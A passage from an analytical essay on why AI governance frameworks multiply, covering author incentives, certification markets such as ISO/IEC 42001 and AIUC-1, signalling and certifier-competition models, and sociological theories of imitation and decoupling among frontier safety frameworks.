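*Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* (Abrahamson, 1996), a reply to critics, insists that psychological and social forces only partly explain why managers adopt fashionable techniques. Managers also look for new techniques because technology and the economy give them new problems. Abrahamson did not think that the techniques were useless or that managers were merely gullible. A hospital whose AI agent has leaked patients' records has a real problem, and fashion may only affect which framework it chooses.

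### Why AI in particular

In every field, academics want citations and consultancies want clients. These motives can explain the growth in AI frameworks only if something about AI makes them unusually strong or unusually unconstrained. Three features of AI could plausibly do so.

One explanation is that an AI framework can take few resources to write. A statement of principles needs a few knowledgeable people and some time, but no laboratory. Frontier safety frameworks offer a rough check, because a company has no reason to write one unless it is developing advanced models. Only a dozen companies have written one, while there are hundreds of AI ethics documents, as we would expect if barriers to entry matter. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since management techniques also take few resources to invent.

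AI also has no authority that could settle on one framework. Floridi describes the international scene as "many stalls, much noise, and no one in charge of the market". Companies, standards bodies, trade bodies and human rights bodies all claim a role, and none can overrule the others. Nuclear technology also lacked such an authority at first. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, more than two decades after the first nuclear explosions. AI governance may also consolidate with time. Floridi doubts it, because AI changes faster and the actors best able to bring order benefit most from the lack of it.

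The third possible explanation is that the outcomes that would expose a bad framework are rare or hidden. A frontier safety framework with thresholds that are too high may look successful for years, because the catastrophes it addresses would be rare even without it. A flaw in a list of security controls should show up sooner, since attackers constantly try techniques such as prompt injection. So if hidden outcomes sustain the growth in frameworks, security frameworks should consolidate faster than others. Google's donation of its risk map fits this prediction, but it is only one case.

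Hidden outcomes are probably the most important of the three. If people could quickly see which frameworks failed, easy entry and the lack of a central authority would do little harm and would allow more of the experiments that Sabel and Zeitlin recommend. Without that feedback, an author can gain citations or clients and never learn whether the framework worked.

### Useful frameworks from self-interested authors

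An author who benefits from writing a framework may still write a good one. AI4People helped Oxford's case for impact, but it also condensed 47 principles into five, and Floridi reports that the EU's AI Act drew on the project's work. The MIT group benefits from citations, and it can earn more by producing a database that people find useful. Similarly, the chemical firms that Maxwell and colleagues studied did reduce pollution.

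The same author can also have a mixed record. Floridi led AI4People and sat on the expert group whose guidelines also fed into the AI Act. He advised or belonged to several corporate self-regulation projects, including Google's short-lived external ethics council, and writes that none of them really changed how top executives behaved. His motives may well have been the same throughout, so they are a poor guide to which projects were worthwhile.

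Floridi suggests looking at the document instead. He lists four signs that a non-binding text may lead to enforceable rules: it has an expiry date or a review process, it prepares for a binding instrument on a stated timetable, it gives specific duties to identifiable actors, and it sets up some monitoring or reporting. He thinks a text with none of these is almost certainly a substitute for enforcement. Most of the prominent international declarations on AI do badly on this test, including those from the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits. The OECD's principles do better because member countries already review one another's progress.

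Floridi's verdict on Seoul seems too harsh if it extends to the company commitments made there. Those commitments gave named companies a specific task and a deadline, and a binding law followed in California. The state law doesn't refute Floridi's argument, which is about international agreements. But the companies that signed stood to gain good publicity whether or not they followed through, and most of them still wrote the documents they had promised.

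## The view that certification markets create demand for frameworks

To sell certificates, an auditor needs a document with requirements specific enough to check. Where none exists, somebody can make money by writing one. This seems to have happened with AI agents. NIST issues no certificates for its AI RMF, but in 2025 a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), drew on that framework, the EU's AI Act and MITRE's ATLAS to write AIUC-1, a standard for agents. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) describes what AIUC-1 adds to them as "clear, auditable requirements", which allow AIUC to certify companies.

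Demand for certificates can't explain most of the growth in frameworks, because few ethical principles, risk taxonomies or frontier safety frameworks are suitable for certification. This demand matters most for the frameworks that businesses pay to follow.

### Who pays for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Suppose the company that sold the hospital its AI agent wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to reassure other hospitals. It can't get one from ISO, which writes standards and leaves certification to others (ISO, 2017).

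The company may start with a consultant, who compares its practices with the standard and helps it fill the gaps. It then hires a certifier. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026) describes the process at the accounting firm's Swiss branch. Auditors first read the company's documents, then interview staff and check that the controls operate in practice. The company corrects any faults they find. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly audits to confirm that the company still meets the standard.

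An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent. The American one, ANAB, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that received its own in May 2025. Some certifiers hold several accreditations for the standard, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists ones from American, Dutch and British bodies.

| Who pays | Who receives the money | What for |
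|---|---|---|
| Anyone who needs the text | Standards bodies | Copies of the standard |
| Certifier | Accreditation body | A check on the certifier's competence |
| AI company | Consultant | Finding and filling gaps before the audit |
| AI company | Certifier | The first audit and the yearly ones |
| Hospital | AI company | The agent, at a price that may include the cost of certification |

The hospital relies on the certificate, but the AI company chooses the certifier and pays it. A strict certifier therefore risks losing clients to a lenient one. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, recognises payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality.

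ISO (2025) added rules for this market in ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier may not advise clients it audits on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It may check whether a client is ready for the audit, but not recommend specific solutions. It may not outsource the certification, and it needs insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.

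These rules separate advice from certification for each client, but one firm can still sell both to different clients. KPMG, for example, offers to help organisations "build a certifiable AI Management System" and also issues certificates.

ISO/IEC 42006 also sets minimum qualifications. An auditor needs an education equivalent to university level, four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. The leader of an audit team normally needs to have taken part in three audits under ISO/IEC 42001. Because few people had done so when ISO published the rules, three audits under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, can count instead until the end of 2027. Until then, someone whose audit experience is all in information security can lead an audit of AI management.

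Clients can ask to withhold confidential material, such as source code. The certifier must decide whether it can do an adequate audit without it, and refuse to go ahead if it can't. The certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products. So the AI company could tell hospitals that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it couldn't use the certificate to put a mark on the agent.

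The market for ISO certificates is large. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001, counted more than 3.28 million valid certificates at the end of 2025, including 1,611,729 for ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. The three largest standards had about 2.95 million between them, which leaves roughly 330,000 for all the others. ISO/IEC 27001 probably makes up much of that remainder, since it had 96,709 a year earlier, according to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore likely to be a small part of the market, as we would expect, since it was published only two years before the count.

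Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 creates demand for other standards. ISO/IEC 42006 expects an audit team to know several of them collectively, including standards on AI risk, impact assessment and data quality. Some of these are older than ISO/IEC 42001, so its certification market can't have caused them to be written, but it gives more people a reason to buy and study them.

### AIUC-1 and its rivals

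AIUC-1 certifies a particular AI agent, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, and AIUC combines an audit of them with thousands of attempts to make the agent misbehave. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The controls include limits on the agent's tools and on how much money it can move, and a log of its actions. A tester then tries to make the agent break those limits.

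AIUC also sells insurance against an agent's failures. According to Insurance Journal, the audit results affect whether a company can get this insurance and how much it costs. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reported the first such policy, which covers voice agents made by ElevenLabs.

AIUC started with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025) and has since raised $40 million (Neely, 2026). By late 2026 it had attracted established auditors. Sensiba, which became fully accredited in November, lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other auditors for AIUC-1 (Sensiba, 2026). BSI also audits companies for the scheme.

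In October AIUC partnered with the AICPA, an influential body that represents American accountants, and the two launched a joint product (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used report on a service company's controls (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The following month the software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn an AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The trade press still reports on a single company's certificate, which suggests that few companies have one.

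AIUC already has competitors. On 5 November 2026 a ratings firm launched a seal for AI products, which AIQA Global advertised in *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026). Established insurers have entered the market too. McGee (2026) reported in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* that the insurer CFC had added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy. If companies can insure their agents elsewhere without an AIUC-1 certificate, they will have less reason to get one.

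Auditors and consultants can profit from each additional standard. One consultancy on AWS Marketplace offers to assess a client's gaps against AIUC-1 and schedule the work alongside ISO/IEC 42001 and CSA STAR for AI. Sensiba audits against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 and says that pursuing both in parallel is practical for many companies.

But AIUC-1 also meets a need. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't test the product itself, and a hospital worried about leaks would want to know whether anyone had tested the agent by attacking it. So AIUC-1 is evidence that new frameworks appear both because they fill gaps in existing ones and because they give auditors something new to sell.

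Certifiers can also encourage demand directly. AIUC urged the Financial Stability Board to recommend that financial institutions consider outside assessment for some high-risk uses of AI. It added that the board need not prescribe a particular certification framework. This may be good advice, but any certifier would benefit if institutions followed it.

### What a certificate can tell a buyer

Buyers want certificates because they can't see how safe a supplier is. A hospital could ask an AI company whether its agent resists hidden instructions, but a careless supplier would give the same reassuring answer as a careful one. In *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026) writes that customers and procurement teams are pressing suppliers to demonstrate how they govern AI. Sigman works for Schellman, which sells audits, but a broader survey partly supports the claim. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report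 of International Standards Users Survey 2025* reports that, across 861 responses, organisations adopt standards mainly for quality and safety, with suppliers' requirements and regulation among their other reasons. The survey covered standards of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of this applies to AI.

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed when a costly signal can be informative. His example was education, which can show employers who is productive even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as productive people find it easier to obtain. Similarly, a certificate separates good suppliers from bad ones only if it costs good suppliers less than they gain from it and costs bad suppliers more than they would gain.

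Suppose a certificate wins a supplier a contract worth 100. A good supplier already has most of the required safeguards, so certification costs it only 60, including the audit. A bad supplier would have to build them from nothing, at a cost of 140. The good supplier would gain 40 from certification and the bad one would lose 40, so only the good one gets certified, and the hospital can safely rely on the certificate.

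If the auditor becomes lenient and accepts documents without checking what staff do, the bad supplier's cost falls to 80, and it gains 20 by getting certified. Both suppliers then have certificates, so the certificates no longer help the hospital tell them apart. An audit can also be too demanding. If certification cost the good supplier 120 and the bad one 200, neither would get certified.

| Audit | Cost to good supplier | Cost to bad supplier | Who gets certified |
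|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 140 | Only the good supplier |
| Lenient | 60 | 80 | Both |
| Too demanding | 120 | 200 | Neither |

Suppliers may keep paying for a lenient certificate even after buyers realise how little it means, because once every supplier has one, a supplier that dropped it would look suspicious. The number of certificates is therefore a poor measure of how informative they are.

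Spence's condition also requires safety to be the reason certification costs some companies less than others. KPMG says the cost of ISO/IEC 42001 certification depends on an organisation's size and complexity, its number of sites and AI uses, the maturity of its governance, and how far it can build on other ISO management systems. Only governance maturity is closely related to safety. A large, careless company that already has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could find the process easier than a small, careful one with no experience of audits, and the certificate would then identify companies that are good at audits.

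### How much a paid certifier reveals

Spence's condition takes the strictness of the certificate as given, but certifiers choose how much to reveal. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), Alessandro Lizzeri studied a monopoly certifier that can discover the quality of each seller's product and decides in advance what to tell buyers and what fee to charge. Lizzeri showed that the certifier may make the most money by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

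For example, suppose that products' values to buyers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that only the seller and the certifier know each product's value. The certifier offers every seller the same certificate for slightly less than 50. If buyers assume that an uncertified product is worth 0, every seller pays. Buyers then expect a certified product to be worth 50, the average for all products, so they have learned nothing from the certificate, and the certifier has collected nearly 50 from every seller. The minimum standard in this example is 0, because every product has some value.

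The certifier would earn much less by publishing exact scores, since the seller of a product worth 20 would pay little to prove it. The most profitable single fee would be 25, which only sellers of products worth at least 50 would pay. The certifier's revenue would average 12.5 across all sellers, a quarter of what it gets by revealing nothing.

AI certification differs somewhat from this model. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate resembles Lizzeri's minimum standard in that a company either has one or doesn't, but many certifiers compete to issue it. AIUC is closer to a monopoly because it is the only issuer of AIUC-1 certificates, although other schemes compete with AIUC-1 itself. Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn about quality. A competitor could attract sellers of the best products by offering an accurate score for a lower fee.

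Sellers may also look for a certifier that suits them. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole showed that a seller with an attractive product tends to choose a certifier sympathetic to sellers, while a seller with a weaker product needs a more credible certifier to persuade buyers.

Suppose hospitals think there is a 60 per cent chance that a well-known company's agent is safe, and a 40 per cent chance that a start-up's is. Neither company is sure whether its own agent is safe. Hospitals will buy an agent only if they think it is at least 70 per cent likely to be safe. A strict certifier passes only safe agents, while a friendly one passes all the safe agents and half of the unsafe ones.

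Out of 100 agents like the well-known company's, the friendly certifier would pass 60 safe agents and 20 unsafe ones. An agent that passed would have a 75 per cent chance of being safe, which is enough for hospitals. The well-known company therefore chooses the friendly certifier, which gives it an 80 per cent chance of passing instead of 60. Out of 100 agents like the start-up's, the friendly certifier would pass 40 safe agents and 30 unsafe ones. An agent that passed would have only a 57 per cent chance of being safe, which is too low for hospitals, so the start-up has to use the strict certifier.

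The start-up is less trusted at first, but its certificate is more informative. This also suggests why a market might support several schemes of differing strictness for the same purpose. A new scheme doesn't have to be better than existing ones to find customers, because it may appeal to companies that want an easier test.

### When competition lowers standards

Competition tends to raise standards if buyers can tell strict certifiers from lenient ones and prefer suppliers certified by the strict ones. If buyers treat all certificates alike, suppliers will want the cheapest and easiest one, and certifiers will compete to provide it. Buyers may find it hard to tell strict ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers from lenient ones, because every accredited certifier audits against the same standard. A later section covers experiments and field studies of auditors that test how often competition lowers standards.

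Concern for its reputation can keep a certifier strict. Suppose leniency would bring a certifier extra business worth 10 a year, but a scandal would cost it future business worth 200. Strictness is more profitable if the yearly chance of a scandal is above 5 per cent, because the expected loss is then more than 10. Reputation therefore works best where failures are common, visible and easy to trace to the certifier. AI failures are often rare or hidden, so a lenient certifier may never lose business over its mistakes.

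Reputation has even less effect when certifiers issue certificates to the same standard. A lenient certifier of ISO/IEC 42001 keeps all the extra fees, but a scandal would damage trust in every other certifier too. Accreditation is meant to prevent this by removing certifiers that fall below the minimum.

AIUC owns the whole AIUC-1 scheme, so it has more to lose from a lenient certificate, but it also has more conflicts of interest. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, sells the insurance and accredits the auditors. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, whose dependence on fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

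AIUC's founders reply that its insurance business gives it a reason to be strict, since it would lose money if certified agents failed. This is a good argument, because AIUC would have to pay claims even if buyers never noticed that its audits were lenient. The argument is weaker the more of each loss AIUC passes on to other insurers. Insurance also gives AIUC little reason to be strict about harms its policies exclude, or about disasters so rare that it could collect premiums for years before one occurred.

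Even a strict AIUC-1 audit may cover less than a buyer expects. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. A hospital, for example, would need to check that the auditors had tested the agent with access to patients' records. Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

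### The case for certification

Defenders of certification can accept much of this and still think certification is worthwhile, because a certificate that doesn't separate good suppliers from bad ones may still improve the bad ones. In the lenient case above, the bad supplier spent 80 to get certified. If half of that went on access controls and staff training, its customers are probably safer. If it all went on paperwork, only the consultant and the certifier gain. KPMG's auditors require companies to correct faults before certifying them, which should spread at least a minimum of good practice, provided the standard's requirements reduce harm.

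Certification can also spare suppliers from answering the same questions repeatedly. Suppose an AI company has 50 customers, and each sends it a questionnaire that takes 20 hours to answer, for a total of 1,000 hours. If a certificate takes 300 hours and every customer accepts it in place of the questionnaire, the company saves 700 hours. Customers save time too, and a small hospital gets the results of a more thorough examination than it could afford alone.

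These savings shrink as certificates multiply. If half the customers want ISO/IEC 42001 and the other half want AIUC-1, the company may need 600 hours for two certificates and save only 400. Four certificates at the same rate would take longer than answering the questionnaires. Overlap between the standards reduces the extra work, and Sensiba says that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have a head start on AIUC-1. The AICPA's joint product may reduce that work further by combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2. ISO/IEC 42006 notes that a scheme for certifying products can reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid testing the same things twice.

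## The view that organisations copy one another to look legitimate

A company may write a safety framework even if no customer asks for one, because similar companies have them and it would look careless without one. Sociologists have studied this kind of pressure since the 1970s. Their work helps explain why frontier safety frameworks share a format and why copying adds to the number of frameworks.

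### Adopting rules to look responsible

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, tried to explain why modern organisations have so many departments, policies and procedures. The usual answer, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, was that formal rules are the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. But researchers who watched organisations closely kept finding that staff broke the rules and that many decisions were never carried out. If the rules didn't control the work, efficiency couldn't fully explain why organisations had them.

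Meyer and Rowan's explanation was that organisations seek legitimacy. Laws, courts, professions and public opinion set expectations about what a properly run organisation should have. An organisation that meets these expectations can more easily attract money, staff and official approval, whether or not meeting them improves its work. Meyer and Rowan call the beliefs behind these expectations "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking the results. A myth in this sense may still be good advice, and some begin as practices that worked well somewhere.

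Several of their examples concern safety and prudence. An organisation needs No Smoking signs, even if nobody enforces them, to avoid charges of negligence. Companies also commission economic analyses that perhaps nobody reads or believes. The analyses reassure investors, and if a plan fails, the managers can show that they decided rationally. A frontier safety framework could protect a company in the same way after an accident.

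Under this theory, an organisation that differs from its peers takes a risk, because it has no accepted way to justify itself. Suppose an AI company concluded that capability thresholds were useless and spent the money meant for them on security instead. It might be right, but after an accident it would have to explain why it had no thresholds when its rivals did. A company with a conventional policy that didn't work would have less to explain.

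These pressures matter most where outsiders can't easily judge results. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate, so schools depend heavily on having the right curriculum and qualified teachers. AI companies resemble both car makers and schools. Customers can check whether a model writes good code, but very few people can check whether its safeguards would stop a determined terrorist. We should therefore expect appearances to influence companies' safety policies more than their products.

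### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell extended this theory in their 1983 paper *The Iron Cage Revisited*. They asked why organisations in the same field become so similar, a process they called isomorphism, and described three mechanisms. Coercive isomorphism comes from laws and pressure from those an organisation depends on. Mimetic isomorphism is imitation, which is most likely when nobody is sure what works. Normative isomorphism comes from professions, whose members carry the same ideas from one employer to the next.

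*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes one of the cases behind the theory, a public television station in New York called WNET. The station relied on government funding, which the Reagan administration had slashed, so it had good reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It also hired consultants, who proposed replacing its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure. WNET ended up looking like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went, because they spread a few models of organisation across the country.

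In a lecture with the same title as the paper, Powell (2023), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, set out when the theory applies. If competition is fierce and rewards performance, organisations in the same niche become alike anyway. Without such competition, they may still become alike if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one of three things is true:

- They face the same formal or informal regulation.
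- Success is ambiguous or unpredictable.
- A profession is establishing itself in the field, or the organisations are subject to certification.

Frontier AI companies compete fiercely, mostly over what their models can do, and few customers choose a model for its developer's safety framework. The other conditions seem to hold too, since the companies know one another well, answer to some of the same governments and can't yet tell which safety policies work. So the theory could apply to their frameworks, though all three mechanisms might be involved.

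### How frontier safety frameworks spread

The order of events helps to separate the mechanisms.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| June to September 2024 | Naver and Magic publish frameworks |
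| February 2025 | Seven more companies publish frameworks |
| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the EU Code of Practice |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act |
| 2026 | Illinois passes its own law on safety frameworks |

Imitation is most plausible for the earliest frameworks. No law required a framework in 2023, and OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic with the same basic design. But the British government had already asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments, so the summit there probably influenced its timing as well.

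Informal coercion explains the frameworks of February 2025 better than imitation does. Seven appeared within about two weeks, around the deadline that the Seoul signatories had accepted, whereas we would expect them to appear gradually if companies had simply been copying rivals. The signatories faced no legal penalty for missing the deadline, but they had made a public promise to governments that could regulate them. Companies could resist this pressure, and METR still lists six signatories without a framework.

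Since then the coercion has become formal, but the laws are based partly on what companies were already doing. Meyer and Rowan had already observed that powerful organisations try to build their own procedures into public rules, as when car makers try to influence the legal standards for cars.

Legislators may copy one another too. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, she presented it as building on California's. A legislator who is unsure how to regulate AI can defend a bill more easily if another state has already passed something similar. Companies also prefer to face the same rules in every state, so similar laws don't necessarily show that legislators were uncertain.

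Professional norms are harder to date, but they could spread through clear channels. METR, then called ARC Evals, published an argument for such policies in the same month that Anthropic published its first one. It now offers to help developers that are exploring them, and has written two example frameworks, including one for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier. METR says these drafts are illustrative and not recommendations, but a company that has never written a framework would find it easiest to start from an example. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also published a list of a framework's components.

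People have also moved between these organisations. Anthropic's founders and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, then founded the research centre where METR began. He was also a trustee of the body that helps to choose Anthropic's board, until he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, in 2024. Advisers also connect California with Europe. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the report that California's governor requested, and Marta Ziosi, a co-author of *Trust but Verify*, both vice-chaired working groups that drafted the EU code.

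These careers show how a shared format could have spread from companies to evaluators and governments, though they don't prove that it spread this way. Few people understood frontier models in 2023, so governments that wanted expert advice had to get it from a small group.

In his lecture, Powell suggests two mechanisms that the 1983 paper left out, and both fit this history. One is proselytising, or championing a practice, as METR did. The other is convening, in which whoever brings organisations together sets the agenda. The Seoul summit, which produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, may have influenced what companies called their documents. Of the five companies that published before 2025, only Google DeepMind has "frontier" in the title that METR lists, but six of the seven that published in February 2025 used the word. Meyer and Rowan regarded shared vocabulary as one of the most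 important signs that organisations are conforming, although similar titles are weak evidence of similar contents.

### Why copying produces many documents

If companies copy one another, it may seem odd that they don't all adopt one text. Anthropic's policy was public, so a rival could have announced that it would follow the same rules.

Companies mostly copy the practice of having a policy, so each company that does so adds a document. No Smoking signs multiply in the same way, because a building's owner can't avoid a charge of negligence by pointing to the sign next door. Twelve companies could publish almost identical frameworks, and a collection of them would still contain twelve documents.

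Governments have reinforced this by asking each company for its own document. Every Seoul signatory promised to publish a framework, and SB 53 requires each large developer to write one. The EU Code of Practice is a shared text, but its safety chapter also requires each signatory to write its own framework. There is good reason for separate documents, because a framework has to specify who in the company can halt a release and which tests its staff will run, and those details can't be the same at every company.

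A company's document also has to be of a recognised kind. METR doesn't count IBM's summary of its governance practices as a framework, because it isn't a policy for managing severe risks. METR has no power over IBM, and says that including a document in its index is not an endorsement. But a company that wants to appear on such lists has a reason to write something that looks like the documents already on them.

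Companies can copy one another without writing new documents. They can all follow ISO/IEC 42001, for example, because each one receives a certificate in its own name. Frontier safety frameworks have no equivalent certificate, so each company has to rely on its own document to show that it is responsible.

Powell notes that isomorphism, the process by which organisations become alike, also leads to unintended diversity in many ways. For example, a practice established in one department may get in the way of another that the whole organisation is trying to adopt. Two AI companies that set out to copy the same model might therefore produce different frameworks, with one building on its strong security team's existing reviews and the other building around its large research group's experiments.

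This explanation works best for frontier safety frameworks, which are a small part of the total. It doesn't explain why there are also risk taxonomies, process guides and lists of security controls. A university group that publishes a taxonomy gains little by resembling everyone else, because it needs to offer something new to attract citations. The rewards of authorship explain such documents better.

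### When policies don't change practice, or practice doesn't help

An organisation that adopts a policy to look legitimate may have little reason to follow it. Meyer and Rowan argued that following such rules often conflicts with working efficiently, while dropping them would lose the organisation support. Many organisations therefore keep the rules but carry out their work separately from them, which sociologists call decoupling. They avoid close inspection and rely on everyone's good faith.

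Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, reviewed research on why organisations struggle to put responsible AI into practice despite having plenty of frameworks and tools, and found that two kinds of decoupling can explain this difficulty. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means-end decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy doesn't achieve its aim.

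Suppose an AI company promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If it releases a model without running the tests, that is policy-practice decoupling. If it runs every test but the questions only cover textbook knowledge, it may keep its promise without learning much about whether a novice with the model could succeed in a laboratory. That is means-end decoupling. Better enforcement would help with the first problem, but the second requires better tests.

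Horneber also found that the people who work on AI systems play a key role because they can drive or inhibit implementation. This gives some support to the simulation by Simons and Broniatowski, in which staff could turn NIST's framework into tasks but struggled to reach anyone with the authority to act. Horneber's review synthesised earlier studies, so it is better evidence that both kinds of decoupling occur than of how common each is.

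Decoupling can happen without cynicism. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without coordinating with one another, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. Similarly, an AI company's executives might decide to skip a promised test, or a product team might miss one by releasing an update without realising that the safety team considered it a new model.

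Outside monitoring should make policy-practice decoupling harder, but it may make means-end decoupling more common. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that means-end decoupling has become the more prevalent and consequential of the two. Growing demands for accountability and transparency put more pressure on organisations to do what their policies say. But monitoring can't easily establish whether an activity is worth doing when the link between the activity and its purpose is unclear.

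SB 53 could have this effect. It requires companies to comply with their own frameworks, so skipping a test may now break the law. An inspector could check from records whether a test took place, but would find it much harder to judge whether the test made a catastrophe less likely. Companies also have an incentive to choose commitments they can easily prove they have kept. Promising to ask a model 500 questions carries less legal risk than promising that the model won't help a terrorist, even though the public cares about the latter.

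According to Bromley and Powell, efforts to monitor such activities make organisations more complex internally, keep them in a state of perpetual reform, and often divert resources from their core goals. Anthropic's separate compliance framework and the frequent revisions of its main policy fit the first two consequences. Perpetual reform would also help to explain why the number of texts keeps growing while the number of companies doesn't. However, a company that was learning quickly from experience would also revise its policy often, so we can't tell from the number of revisions which is happening. On the third consequence, nobody has published figures showing whether compliance work is taking staff away from safety research.

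### How much copying explains

Researchers may be too quick to see imitation. In 1999, Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein showed that scholars who used DiMaggio and Powell's paper favoured the mimetic mechanism over the coercive and normative ones. But all three can produce the same pattern. A study might find, for example, that companies were more likely to publish a safety framework once many of their rivals had done so. Imitation could explain this, but so could governments pressing all the companies at once, or the same advisers visiting them in turn. The number of companies with frameworks rose from five at the end of 2024 to twelve in March 2025. The exact dates suggest that the deadline mattered more than imitation, though someone who knew only the totals might well conclude that the companies were copying one another.

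Organisations can also adopt similar practices because they face the same problem. Two developers worried about biological weapons would probably both test their models for relevant knowledge, even if neither had heard of the other. Meyer and Rowan accepted that practical demands and the search for legitimacy can both make organisations alike.

McGee's (2024) study of British finance, *Approaching Emergent Risks*, shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In the summer of 2023, McGee interviewed nine people, each from a different financial firm, about how their firms managed the risks of AI. They said there was no established best practice, which is when we would expect firms to copy one another. The firms all had people check the systems' outputs, tested models thoroughly, and split responsibility for risk between those closest to the models and separate oversight teams.

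Participants linked the human checks and the testing to financial regulation, but McGee concluded that regulatory pressure explained only part of the similarity. Another likely reason is that the practices were useful. An investment manager said it didn't matter whether a person or a machine had generated a trade, because "the override catches it as it happens". A firm would want that protection even if it had no regulator and no rivals to copy.

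The firms also differed in ways that reflected their needs. Four had added AI to existing systems, mostly models for predicting investments, and kept the risk controls they already had. Four others used it for new purposes, such as analysing clients, and changed their controls to suit. The ninth avoided AI because its existing models were transparent and worked well.

This is modest evidence. McGee spoke to one person per firm, none of whom worked in a risk team, and found three of them through referrals, which may have made the sample more uniform. The interviews took place over a single summer, so they show that the firms were similar but not that they had become more similar. Banks and asset managers have also had decades of regulation, unlike frontier AI developers.

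The theory has gaps, some of which Powell acknowledges. He says coercive isomorphism sounds like "resource dependence", an older theory in which organisations comply with whoever controls the resources they need. He also thinks the theory needs an account of how established practices disappear. Without one, it can explain why AI companies adopted safety commitments but not why some later weakened them.

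The theory also risks explaining every outcome. A supporter can attribute similar frameworks to isomorphism, different ones to unintended diversity, and ignored ones to decoupling. To be useful, the theory has to rule something out. If companies adopt safety practices mainly to look legitimate, they should rarely abandon a respected practice just because it doesn't work. So it would count against the theory if several companies published evidence that a popular safety test was useless and then dropped it despite public criticism.

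## Whether frameworks resemble one another because of evidence or copying

Each of the four explanations for the growth in frameworks predicts different content. If authors write for users with different needs, frameworks should differ where those needs differ. If authors mainly want credit, frameworks should present familiar ideas under new names, because an exact repeat of an existing framework would earn little credit. If certifiers create the demand, frameworks should consist of requirements an auditor can check, such as keeping a log. If organisations copy one another to look legitimate, their frameworks should share wording and structure even where their needs differ.

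Why frameworks resemble one another also matters to anyone choosing safety measures. Agreement among a dozen organisations is a good reason to adopt a measure if each concluded separately that it works, but a much weaker one if eleven of them copied the twelfth.

### Frontier safety frameworks and the laws based on them

In December 2025, METR checked twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks for nine elements.

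| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
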